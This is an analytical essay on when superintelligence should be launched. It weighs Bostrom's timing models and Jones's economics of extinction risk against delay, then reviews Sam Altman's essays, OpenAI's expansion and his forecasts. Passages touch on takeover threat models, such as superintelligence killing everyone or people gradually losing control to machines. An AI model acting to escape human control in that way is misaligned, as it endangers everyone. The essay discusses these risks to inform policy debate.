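People in the industry still use an argument Yudkowsky made when he was young, that delaying AI condemns living people to die of old age. Dario Amodei has connected his hopes for AI with his father's illness, and the investor Marc Andreessen holds that slowing AI kills people. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, getting it a year later would result in tens of millions more deaths.

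Nick Bostrom has developed the argument in two papers, 23 years apart. He found that safety mattered far more than speed when he counted everyone who could ever live, but he often found reasons to hurry when he counted only people alive today.

### Everyone who could ever live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays settling other star systems. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If an average star could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. Bostrom's estimate rose to about 10^29 lives a second when he assumed that future people would be minds running on computers powered by the stars.

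Bostrom concluded that total utilitarians should put safety ahead of speed, even though these numbers seem to favor haste. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being and count people who might exist equally with people who do. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or ten million years. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten million years in exchange for that reduction. The number of stars doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. Safety comes first because extinction is permanent, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades.

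The paper's subtitle refers to the cost of delay, but "astronomical waste" now usually means the loss from extinction, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*.

### People alive now

The 2003 paper also has a short section on people who reject total utilitarianism. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist, not because it stops others from being born. If people now alive will otherwise die at a normal age, each would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a harm Bostrom put in the same range as poverty and disease. But if technology might stop ageing within their lifetimes, they have a great deal to gain from living to see it, and they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

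In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the deaths that delay would allow against the risk of building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that is fatal if untreated, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by refusing to play.

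The simplest version of his model needs only three numbers. Suppose someone has L years left without superintelligence and would have M years if it went well, and let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching gives (1 − x)M years on average, and never launching gives L. Launching therefore gives more years whenever

x < 1 − L/M

Bostrom sets L at 40, because world life expectancy is about 73 and half of all people are younger than about 30. For M, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. At that constant rate, people would live about 1,400 years on average. With these numbers, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

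The result depends heavily on M. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the break-even risk would be 33%. It would also vary a lot with age. With the same 20-year gain, someone with five years left would break even at 80%, and someone with sixty years left at 25%. Death is also the worst outcome in the model. A commenter on the paper pointed out that a few people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and anyone who considers that worse than death should accept less risk.

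Bostrom told critics that the calculation doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that average life expectancy goes up.

### What changes if people can wait

Nobody has to choose between launching superintelligence today and giving it up for ever. People can wait while researchers make it safer, though some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's next model, a share m₀ of people die each year before superintelligence and a much smaller share m₁ afterwards. He sets these at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The risk that the launch kills everyone falls steadily at a rate r. The best time to launch is when that risk has come down to

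p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety research reduces the risk by 10% a year (r ≈ 0.105), p* is about 19%. At that level of risk, another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would lose about as many lives as it saved.

If safety research achieves nothing, r is zero and the formula gives 97% again, so the 97% figure applies only if that research is useless. If research halves the risk every year, the best time to launch is when the risk is about 3%. People who quote the paper for its tolerance of risk should also quote the 3% figure.

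The wait also depends on the starting risk. With 10% progress a year, the model gives a wait of eight months if the starting risk is 20% and more than nine years if it is 50%. The wait is short when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when progress is very fast, because most of the danger is soon gone.

Bostrom then makes his assumptions about people's preferences more realistic. The table shows the results of his formulas for a starting risk of 50% and, in the cases where the risk falls, a decline of 10% a year.

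| How people value years of life | Break-even risk, now or never | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years equally | 97% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Later years less, by 3% a year | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after AI is twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| The same, and each extra year adds less | 61% | 21% | 8.4 years |

Discounting makes the largest difference because most of the benefit of a very long life lies far in the future. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years now, while 40 years are worth 18.

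The diminishing value of extra years matters less. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. Bostrom represents this by raising the number of years to the power 0.74, a value he takes from health economics. Someone with these preferences would take the gamble only if the chance of death were below 40%. But 1,400 years is 35 times 40 years, a gain so large that without discounting the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 93%. The health economists were studying lives of ordinary length, so nobody knows whether the exponent holds for a thousand years.

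A more serious problem is that Bostrom's waiting times rest on too high a death rate. He assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which would be about 200 million people. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the population. The 2.5% rate fits the average person's remaining life of about 40 years, but deaths are concentrated in old age, so far fewer people die in the next few years than the model assumes. This doesn't affect the now-or-never calculation, which uses only averages, but it does change how many people would die during a short wait. With the real death rate, and if the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the risk level at which it is best to launch drops from 19% to about 6%, though it rises a little as people now alive get older. From a starting risk of 20%, the best wait becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months.

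Concern for future people also lengthens the wait. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20%, again falling by 10% a year, the optimal wait grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%, and people alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

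Whether people care that much about future generations is disputed. Another commenter said that, under a person-affecting policy, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments act more as if they serve living citizens than all possible future people, and gave public debt as an example. He may be right about governments, but most voters would surely object to a policy that gave no weight to whether anyone lived after them. Bostrom himself calls the person-affecting view only one component of a more plausible view.

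Even someone who counts all future people should not delay AI forever, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed that danger against the risk from AI and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

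### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have AGI and then pause before deploying it widely. He argues that safety researchers now have to work without the system they most need to study. Once it exists, they can test it, watch how it fails and use it to help with the research. He supposes that safety progress would then be very fast for a few months, fairly fast for another year, and slower after that. At the rates he chooses, the risk roughly halves in the first 1.3 years.

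In one of his scenarios, AGI is ten years away, the extinction risk starts at 20%, and research lowers it by 5% a year until AGI arrives. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 3.6 months after AGI arrives and launch at a risk of about 8%. If developers can make AGI arrive sooner, the best plan is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of about 10%. The faster plan adds two percentage points of extinction risk and brings the launch nine years forward. At real death rates, about 7% of people alive now would die in those nine years, so the faster plan is still better on a person-affecting view.

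But the calculation assumes a starting risk of 20% whether developers race to build AGI or take ten years, and racing may well make it less safe. The plan also requires a developer to pause for over a year while holding the most valuable product in history, though Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. Companies have commercial reasons to follow his advice to hurry and ignore his advice to pause, and if they do, they launch at a risk of 20%.

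Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, predicted in the comments that people would cite Bostrom's paper as vague support for acceleration and forget its assumptions. Clark (2026) headed his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he mentioned that a pause might make sense at the very end. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly a case for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from speed than most people.

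### How much risk is wealth worth?

Bostrom's argument is about years of life. The industry also promises riches, and Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has calculated how much extinction risk those would justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a percentage g and carries a chance δ of ending the world. It is worth continuing as long as

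v < g/δ

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists infer from the risks people take that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to them, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10% a year at a 1% annual risk, g/δ is 10, which is greater than v, so society should use AI. But v rises as people get richer, and society should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

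How soon they should stop depends on how much extra money improves a life. Jones first tries logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so v rises very slowly. People should then use AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a one-in-three risk of extinction. But if the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and they should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the actual risk precisely enough to choose between 40 years and none.

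He then tries a utility function that flattens faster than a logarithmic one, so that well-being approaches a ceiling as people get richer. A parameter γ measures how quickly utility flattens, and γ = 1 gives logarithmic utility. With γ = 2 and a 1% annual risk of extinction, people should use AI for only four and a half years, which makes them 57% richer at a total extinction risk of 4%.

In a second model, the extinction risk is one-off, and AI may also halve death rates, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

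| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the results for logarithmic utility unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. With those values, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of only a few percent, because a person can enjoy only so much of it. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because that gain, like the loss from extinction, is measured in years of life. So a company's case for accepting a serious risk of extinction is weak if it rests on abundance without cures for disease, at least when the company speaks for people who are already comfortable.

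Poorer people could reasonably accept more risk for money. With γ = 2, an American with average consumption should accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth, and someone who consumes half as much should accept up to 4%. This assumes the growth reaches both of them.

Jones finds that if people care about all future generations equally and AI would permanently double everyone's life expectancy, they should accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste*, but it follows only if they have to choose now or never. If they could wait and get the same long lives at a lower risk, accepting a 50% risk would be a terrible choice for anyone who cares about the distant future. Jones agrees that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations would apply from then on. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024) extended the model to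 include safety progress during a pause. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025 and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

Jones's figures also suggest that safety is worth a lot of money. Americans value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each of them, or two and a half years of consumption. His *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025) starts from what the United States gave up to limit deaths from Covid-19.

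### Who may take the risk for everyone

Bostrom compares launching a superintelligence to having surgery, but patients decide about their own surgery, while a few companies or governments would decide about superintelligence for everyone else. Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analogy has a utilitarian planner make the decision and ignores the patient's own preferences. Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs is useful whoever decides. He also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

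People impose risks on one another without asking. Drivers put pedestrians in some danger, and power stations do the same to people who live nearby. Most people accept this because the risks are small and they benefit from cars and electricity themselves. Victims can also sue, and voters can change the rules. A gamble on superintelligence would be much harder to justify in this way. The risk may be large, no one can opt out, and if it killed everyone, no one would be left to compensate or to change the rules.

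The best justification left is that everyone would have good reason to agree, because everyone's prospects would improve. That requires the benefits to reach each person, but Bostrom's model uses averages. If the treatments reached only a tenth of people, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the break-even risk would be 77%. But the other nine-tenths would bear the risk and get no extra years, so their own break-even risk would be zero unless AI improved their lives in some other way. Anyone who uses the argument to call for speed should therefore give the public a credible plan for getting the treatments to everyone.

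Some people don't want to live for centuries. For someone who places no value on years beyond a normal lifespan, M equals L, and only a better life could justify the gamble. If life became twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50%. Bostrom thinks that people who say seventy years are enough are mostly objecting to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. He may well be right about what most people would want, but they would still have to be asked, just as a doctor has to ask a patient even after guessing the answer correctly.

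Bostrom's strongest point is that delaying AI, like gambling on it, can harm people without their consent. Old and sick people may die because younger and healthier people preferred to wait. Bostrom adds that if society should give priority to the worst off, it should develop AI faster, because people who are poor, ill or near death have less to lose and less time.

The strength of this argument depends on whether killing people is worse than failing to save them. One commenter compared Bostrom's gamble with a scheme that kills 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The two are equivalent in the simple model, but almost everyone would find the scheme monstrous. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat going out and killing people differently from "allowing technological progress to continue". But if that distinction matters at all, it hurts his own argument,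 because it favours waiting. People who launch a system that they know might kill everyone are doing more than allowing progress to continue, whereas people who wait are allowing deaths from old age that they did not cause.

Jones's model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people disagree, and that the acceptable risks could be lower if they are right. A disaster that kills a tenth of humanity leaves survivors who can rebuild and have children, and most people care about that.

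### Could less powerful AI deliver the cures?

The argument for speed is weaker if people can get life-extending medicine without superintelligence. If ordinary research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, far fewer people would die during a year's delay. In Bostrom's timing formula, if safety work reduces the risk from launching by 10% a year, the level of risk below which launching is better than waiting would fall from 19% to about 4%.

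Bostrom accepts the principle. He considers a case in which death rates fall to the level of healthy 20-year-olds just as AGI becomes available. If the risk is 50% and safety progress follows the pattern he usually assumes, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years if people discount the future at only 1.5%. He also writes that if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to delay AGI for 50 years, since most people could expect to be alive at the end.

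Several commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. One called the choice between superintelligence and no progress a false dichotomy. Bostrom answered that research on ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In the paper he doubts that near-AGI systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. The same delays would slow a superintelligence's treatments, but his model assumes that death rates fall as soon as the superintelligence is launched.

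AI systems that people still direct may advance biology as they have begun to advance mathematics, though how far they can do so is uncertain. Ageing may be so complicated that any system able to cure it would be close to AGI and carry some of the same dangers. Even so, a company that believes delay causes deaths should devote much of its effort to medicine now. If it mostly builds coding tools and chatbots, it has to explain how those will save the people who are dying this year.

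Cryonics, another gamble on a very long life, preserves people at low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Under the formula 1 − L/M, it is worth trying even if it will probably fail, because a dead person has no years left to lose. It also puts nobody else at risk. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, yet hardly anyone signs up. Cost and embarrassment explain part of this, but the low uptake also suggests that most people value a small chance of extra centuries much less than his simple model implies.

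### Does delay make AI safer?

The waiting times all depend on how fast the risk falls, which no one has measured. In Bostrom's basic model, with an initial risk of 50%, the best choice is to launch immediately if research lowers the risk by 1% a year, and to wait almost four years if research lowers it by 50% a year. People who agree about ethics and the present danger can therefore still disagree about a pause because they expect the risk to fall at different rates.

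Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a badly designed pause could raise the risk. Work could move to secret programmes or to less careful countries. A pause with an exemption for national security could shift AI development to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving while large training runs stopped, so AI would advance abruptly when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and then nobody would ever get the benefits.

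One commenter replied that most of these describe failed pauses, and that a real pause would also stop work on chips and algorithms. That is true, but governments can attempt a pause without being able to ensure that it succeeds, so they have to consider how likely each kind of failure is. Advocates of speed have the same problem, since "swift to harbor" can also fail, and that failure could kill everyone.

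Bostrom prefers a late pause in which the leading developer uses its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He thinks the leaders are currently too close for this, and suggests that in such cases the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. He warns that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

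Developers can also use evidence to decide how long to wait. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. A dangerous system is more likely to fail each test, so developers launch early after a run of passes and late after a run of failures. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait, from 1.5 to 3 years, and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, but people are still better off on balance. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to stop a launch when the system fails a test.

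## Sam Altman's essays and OpenAI's expansion

Sam Altman's first posts about superintelligence, written before OpenAI existed, were warnings. In "Machine intelligence, part 1" (February 2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought it was more likely to be indifferent to people than hostile, and that indifference could be enough to kill them. He promised no benefits and gave no date. He thought it was very hard to know how close such a machine was, and he criticised people who felt sure it was very far off.

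In Part 2, published in March, Altman asked all governments to regulate the work. He suggested that, past a certain stage, developers be required to use computers cut off from the internet, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of their code. He also wanted governments to fund groups that complied. In May he proposed a laboratory to Musk, and by June he was suggesting that they delay a letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way.

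### Cheap goods and a dividend

In March 2021, when OpenAI was already selling access to a language model, Altman published "Moore's Law for Everything", an essay about wealth. He predicted that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that. He argued that labour makes up much of the cost of most goods, so machines that did the labour would make the goods cheap. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, a $320,000 house would cost $10,000 after ten years.

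The danger Altman discussed in 2021 was poverty. He thought that if labour lost its value, the owners of companies and land would collect most of the gains, and most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed that the US government levy an annual tax of 2.5% on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of private land, and distribute the proceeds to every adult. He calculated that within a decade 250 million Americans would each get about $13,500 a year.

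This proposal went against his company's interests. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the tax would have taken $12.5 billion worth of its shares each year. Altman later stopped advocating the tax in his essays. By 2025 he wrote only that a richer world could "seriously entertain new policy ideas", without naming any.

### Two essays with dates

"The Intelligence Age" (September 2024), which discourse analysts have since studied closely, gave a rough date for superintelligence. Altman thought it might arrive in "a few thousand days", a phrase that IBM's *AI superintelligence* credits with restarting the debate. Two thousand days from the essay is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. He expected fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics to eventually become commonplace. The harm he singled out was disruption to the labour market,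 and he did not mention extinction. He wanted more chips and energy because he thought that without enough of them, nations would fight wars over AI and it would mostly serve the rich.

Nine months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was past the event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. He expected AI systems to find new insights in 2026 and robots to do real-world tasks in 2027. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but people would find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution.

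Altman has been inconsistent about whether the singularity has begun. In the summer of 2026 he said that people were in the singularity, but by December he thought they were "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026).

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman warned that a small misalignment does a lot of damage when hundreds of millions of people use the system, and he suggested a two-step plan. Researchers would first solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people collectively want in the long term. He gave social media feeds as an example of misalignment, because they exploit people's short-term impulses to keep them scrolling. Companies would then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. He asked society to start discussing what limits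 to set on users' freedom, but did not call for legislation.

### Intelligence at the price of electricity

*The Gentle Singularity* also gives an economic reason to expect abundance, based on three feedback loops. AI speeds up the research that improves AI, which Altman calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Revenue from AI pays for data centres that run more of it. And once people have built perhaps a million humanoid robots the ordinary way, the robots can mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots, chips and data centres. Altman argues that as machines take over this production, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of the electricity it uses.

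The cost of one answer from an AI system is roughly

e·p + K/N

where e is the energy the answer uses, p is the price of energy, K is the cost of building the data centre, and N is the number of answers it gives before it wears out. Altman puts e at 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for the electricity in about 29,000 answers. His forecast amounts to saying that K/N will almost vanish.

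The cost of AI would have to fall a long way to approach the cost of electricity. OpenAI's Stargate programme of data centres, announced in January 2025, set out to spend $500 billion on about 10 gigawatts of capacity, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Running one gigawatt at full capacity for five years uses about $4.4 billion of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the equipment lasts five years, construction costs about eleven times as much as power. If robots cut the construction bill by 90%, it would still be larger than the electricity bill. They would have to cut it by more than 99% to bring the total within 10% of the cost of electricity alone.

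Answers can get much cheaper without robots, because better chips and software produce more answers with the same building and power. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% around the time Altman published the essay. But such improvements lower both parts of the cost, so they don't bring the total closer to the price of electricity. Hard problems also take far more than one answer. In December 2026 Altman described swarms of ten thousand AI agents working on a single problem.

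Altman ended the essay by saying that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made the original promise about electricity in 1954. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheap, but the power stations were expensive, and electricity is still metered. Data centres are also expensive for now.

In the December interview, Altman added that AI would be "massively deflationary" and that gross domestic product (GDP) might fall while life got much better. This is possible because GDP in current dollars falls if prices drop faster than output rises, and even inflation-adjusted GDP leaves out much of the value of things people get free. But his claim also means that weak growth would not be evidence against his promise, so anyone testing it has to look at what people can afford and how healthy they are.

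### Chips, power and capital

If cheap intelligence leads to all other progress, a shortage of computers delays that progress. Altman made this argument most directly in "Abundant Intelligence", a September 2025 post. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI might work out how to cure cancer, or how to give every student on Earth a personal tutor. If computing power was short, someone would have to choose between the two. Nobody wanted to make that choice, so he concluded that OpenAI should build more. This is the same argument as the one that people die when AI is delayed, applied to data centres. He wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week.

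By November 2025 OpenAI's commitments had grown to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to Altman, while its revenue was heading for about $20 billion a year. In October the company had asked the White House to aim for 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year and to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. Altman also had a personal interest in energy, as an investor in the fusion company Helion and, until April 2025, chairman of the nuclear company Oklo.

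That October, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman who would insure all this. Altman replied that AI's economic impact would be so large that the federal government would end up as "the insurer of last resort", though he did not want the government to write the companies' ordinary insurance. Still, if he is right, taxpayers who never agreed to the investment would bear part of the loss from a bad failure.

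Altman also addressed why a company that sells chatbots shouldn't instead work directly on curing diseases and license the results, a question raised by the argument from lives saved. He said that new science would be the most important thing OpenAI did and would eventually make the most money. But he thought the world was more likely to improve if OpenAI gave everybody a cheap superintelligence and let them decide what to do with it. Some people might only ever book hotels with it, he said, while others would start companies or make art. This is a reasonable case for a general-purpose product, but a weaker one for urgency, because it doesn't commit the new computers to medicine.

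OpenAI's conduct in 2025 fits badly with Altman's argument in "Abundant Intelligence" that a shortage of computing power might force a choice between curing cancer and improving education. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* recounts a 2026 podcast interview in which Altman said that OpenAI had worried early in 2025 that revenue would not keep up with its purchases of computing power. The company went into consumer apps and media partly so that it would have a use for the chips if sales were slow. It launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, a week after the essay appeared.

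The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can need more computers in the long run and still fear having too many next year. Altman now calls the worry absurd, because the industry's revenue grew faster than anyone expected. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview, reports that OpenAI later gave up Sora to free computing power and staff for general knowledge work and science. But the order of events suggests that OpenAI bought the computers because it expected AI in general to be valuable, and that the cure for cancer was the most appealing example.

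Altman asked for less regulation as OpenAI's building programme grew. In May 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) argued that almost all uses of existing AI should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens" and that companies should not face fifty different sets of state rules. It treated superintelligence as a separate case. Altman seems to want light rules for chatbots and strict ones for superintelligence, and those positions are consistent. But the licensing he opposed in 2025 was much like the licensing he had requested in 2023, and the main change since then was that his company had far more to lose from it.

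### How his forecasts have done

Most of Altman's dated forecasts are not yet due. Those that are have done well.

| Forecast | Made | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | 2021 | 2026 | Correct |
| AI agents do real cognitive work | June 2025 | 2025 | Correct, but they already existed |
| AI systems find new insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Correct, and too cautious |
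| Robots do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Two or three people run a billion-dollar company with AI | October 2025 | About April 2028 | Not yet due |
| Thinking programs do assembly-line work | 2021 | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Superintelligence | 2024 | About 2030–2032 | Not yet due |

AI's results in mathematics went further than the phrase "novel insights" suggested. In October 2025 Altman saw only "tiny glimmers" of new science in OpenAI's GPT-5 and thought there was a chance that GPT-6 would really produce it. By late 2026 AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof had thrown the mathematical world into disarray. Altman said in December that almost nobody in AI or mathematics had foreseen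 this at the start of the year. He had seen a model write more than ten million lines of computer-checkable proof in a few hours.

Mathematics is the easiest science for AI in one respect, because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Altman expects biology and medicine to come next but says he doesn't know how much the need for physical experiments will slow them down. Even when researchers create a drug with AI, testing it can take a long time. Sanders cites one such drug, rentosertib for lung disease, as a sign that the medical promise is coming true, but its current trial is due to enrol 320 patients over 52 weeks, much like a trial of any other drug.

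The robot forecast is too vague to score. Industrial robots have worked in car factories since the 1960s, so Altman presumably meant general-purpose machines that can take on unfamiliar jobs. In the 2026 interview that 龙 recounts, he expected robots to have their "ChatGPT moment", when the public adopts them, in two or three years, which would be 2028 or 2029. That timing is consistent with the forecast that capable robots would exist in 2027, but it means the self-building supply chain his electricity argument depends on is still some way off.

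Altman has predicted AI's capabilities more reliably than the speed of its adoption. He told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that after GPT-4 came out in 2023, he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, but that he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people. He admitted that he still copied and pasted from his email instead of leaving it to OpenAI's agent. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he had reported that scientists were already two or three times as productive with AI. The economist Robin Hanson asked in reply whether their wages shouldn't have risen as much. Wages can rise less than productivity because salaries adjust slowly and employers keep some of the gain. But abundance in Altman's sense has to reach people outside the laboratory eventually, and forecasts of what models can do don't establish when that will happen.

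### Why "gentle"?

Altman expected the singularity to feel manageable because people get used to things, so that "wonders become routine", and because progress follows "one smooth curve" that always looks steep ahead and flat behind.

The second reason describes exponential growth, the case *a* = 1 in the equation dI/dt = c·I^a, in which people always have the same amount of time to adjust to the next doubling. But the feedback loops Altman describes could push *a* above 1, and each doubling would then give people less time to adjust than the last. He also considers the possibility that AI will do ten years of research in a month, 120 times the normal pace, but does not explain why that would still feel gentle.

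In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the safety plan in Altman's essay as "solve alignment" and objected that it neither explained how to do this nor suggested that it might be difficult. He wrote that people can adapt to a great deal, but not to something that kills them or takes away the resources they need to live. Altman had also reassured readers that in the 2030s they would still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz noted that people did those things in 1000 BCE, so the reassurance promised little more than that they would be alive.

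Mowshowitz's objection to the plan's second step holds even if the first succeeds. If superintelligent systems act on what people collectively want, individual users can't be free to direct them however they like, and someone has to decide what the collective wants. If instead everyone directs their own superintelligence, he asks what would stop people from gradually losing control to machines that are better than humans at everything. He doubts the comparison with the Industrial Revolution for the same reason. Displaced farmers found jobs that machines could not do, but a superintelligence could do the new jobs too. In chess, a person working with a program could for a time beat a program playing alone, but eventually the person no longer added anything.

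Mowshowitz was more forgiving of the essay's lack of specific policies. The journalist Matt Yglesias had wanted Altman and others to say which new ideas they had in mind, but Mowshowitz thought silence might be prudent, because anyone who names a painful trade-off before it becomes unavoidable invites attack. He still thought the essay's message was, in effect, that everything would be fine and nobody should regulate Altman.

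James Pethokoukis, an economic policy writer who favours faster growth, was more sympathetic. In *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, he called the essay a serious piece meant to inform and persuade. He guessed that Altman was responding to Dario Amodei's warnings about mass unemployment and to a Pew survey in which only 17% of Americans took a positive view of AI, compared with 56% of experts. Pethokoukis wrote that Altman made people less likely to resist superintelligence by presenting it as inevitable but gradual.

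Pethokoukis was inclined to expect a gentle transition because important technologies have usually taken a long time to move from the laboratory into the economy. But he doubted the dates, because in June 2025 he could see no sign of such rapid change in economic data, business adoption or financial markets. His reason for expecting a gentle transition is better than Altman's, and Altman's later remarks about inertia support it. But it also weakens the promise of abundance, because if AI spreads slowly enough for the transition to be gentle, most of the abundance will come slowly too. And it applies only while people decide how fast to adopt AI, so it gives no grounds for expecting a gentle transition if a system acts without waiting for them.

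### From solving alignment to setting limits

Altman's tone changed during 2026. TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* reported that the principles he published that spring mentioned AGI only in passing, though achieving it had been OpenAI's purpose. In June he and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and that doing so would be unfulfilling and dangerous. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that they expected AI to do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside human researchers.

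In the August interview with Senra, Altman said he feared both that AI might become too capable for people to control and that people might concentrate power in a few hands to prevent this. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes his view that the right approach is "for people to deeply control the future". He still thought companies learn to make AI safe mainly by releasing it, reporting what goes wrong and correcting it. He offered ChatGPT's billion users as evidence, but this method depends on mistakes being small enough to correct.

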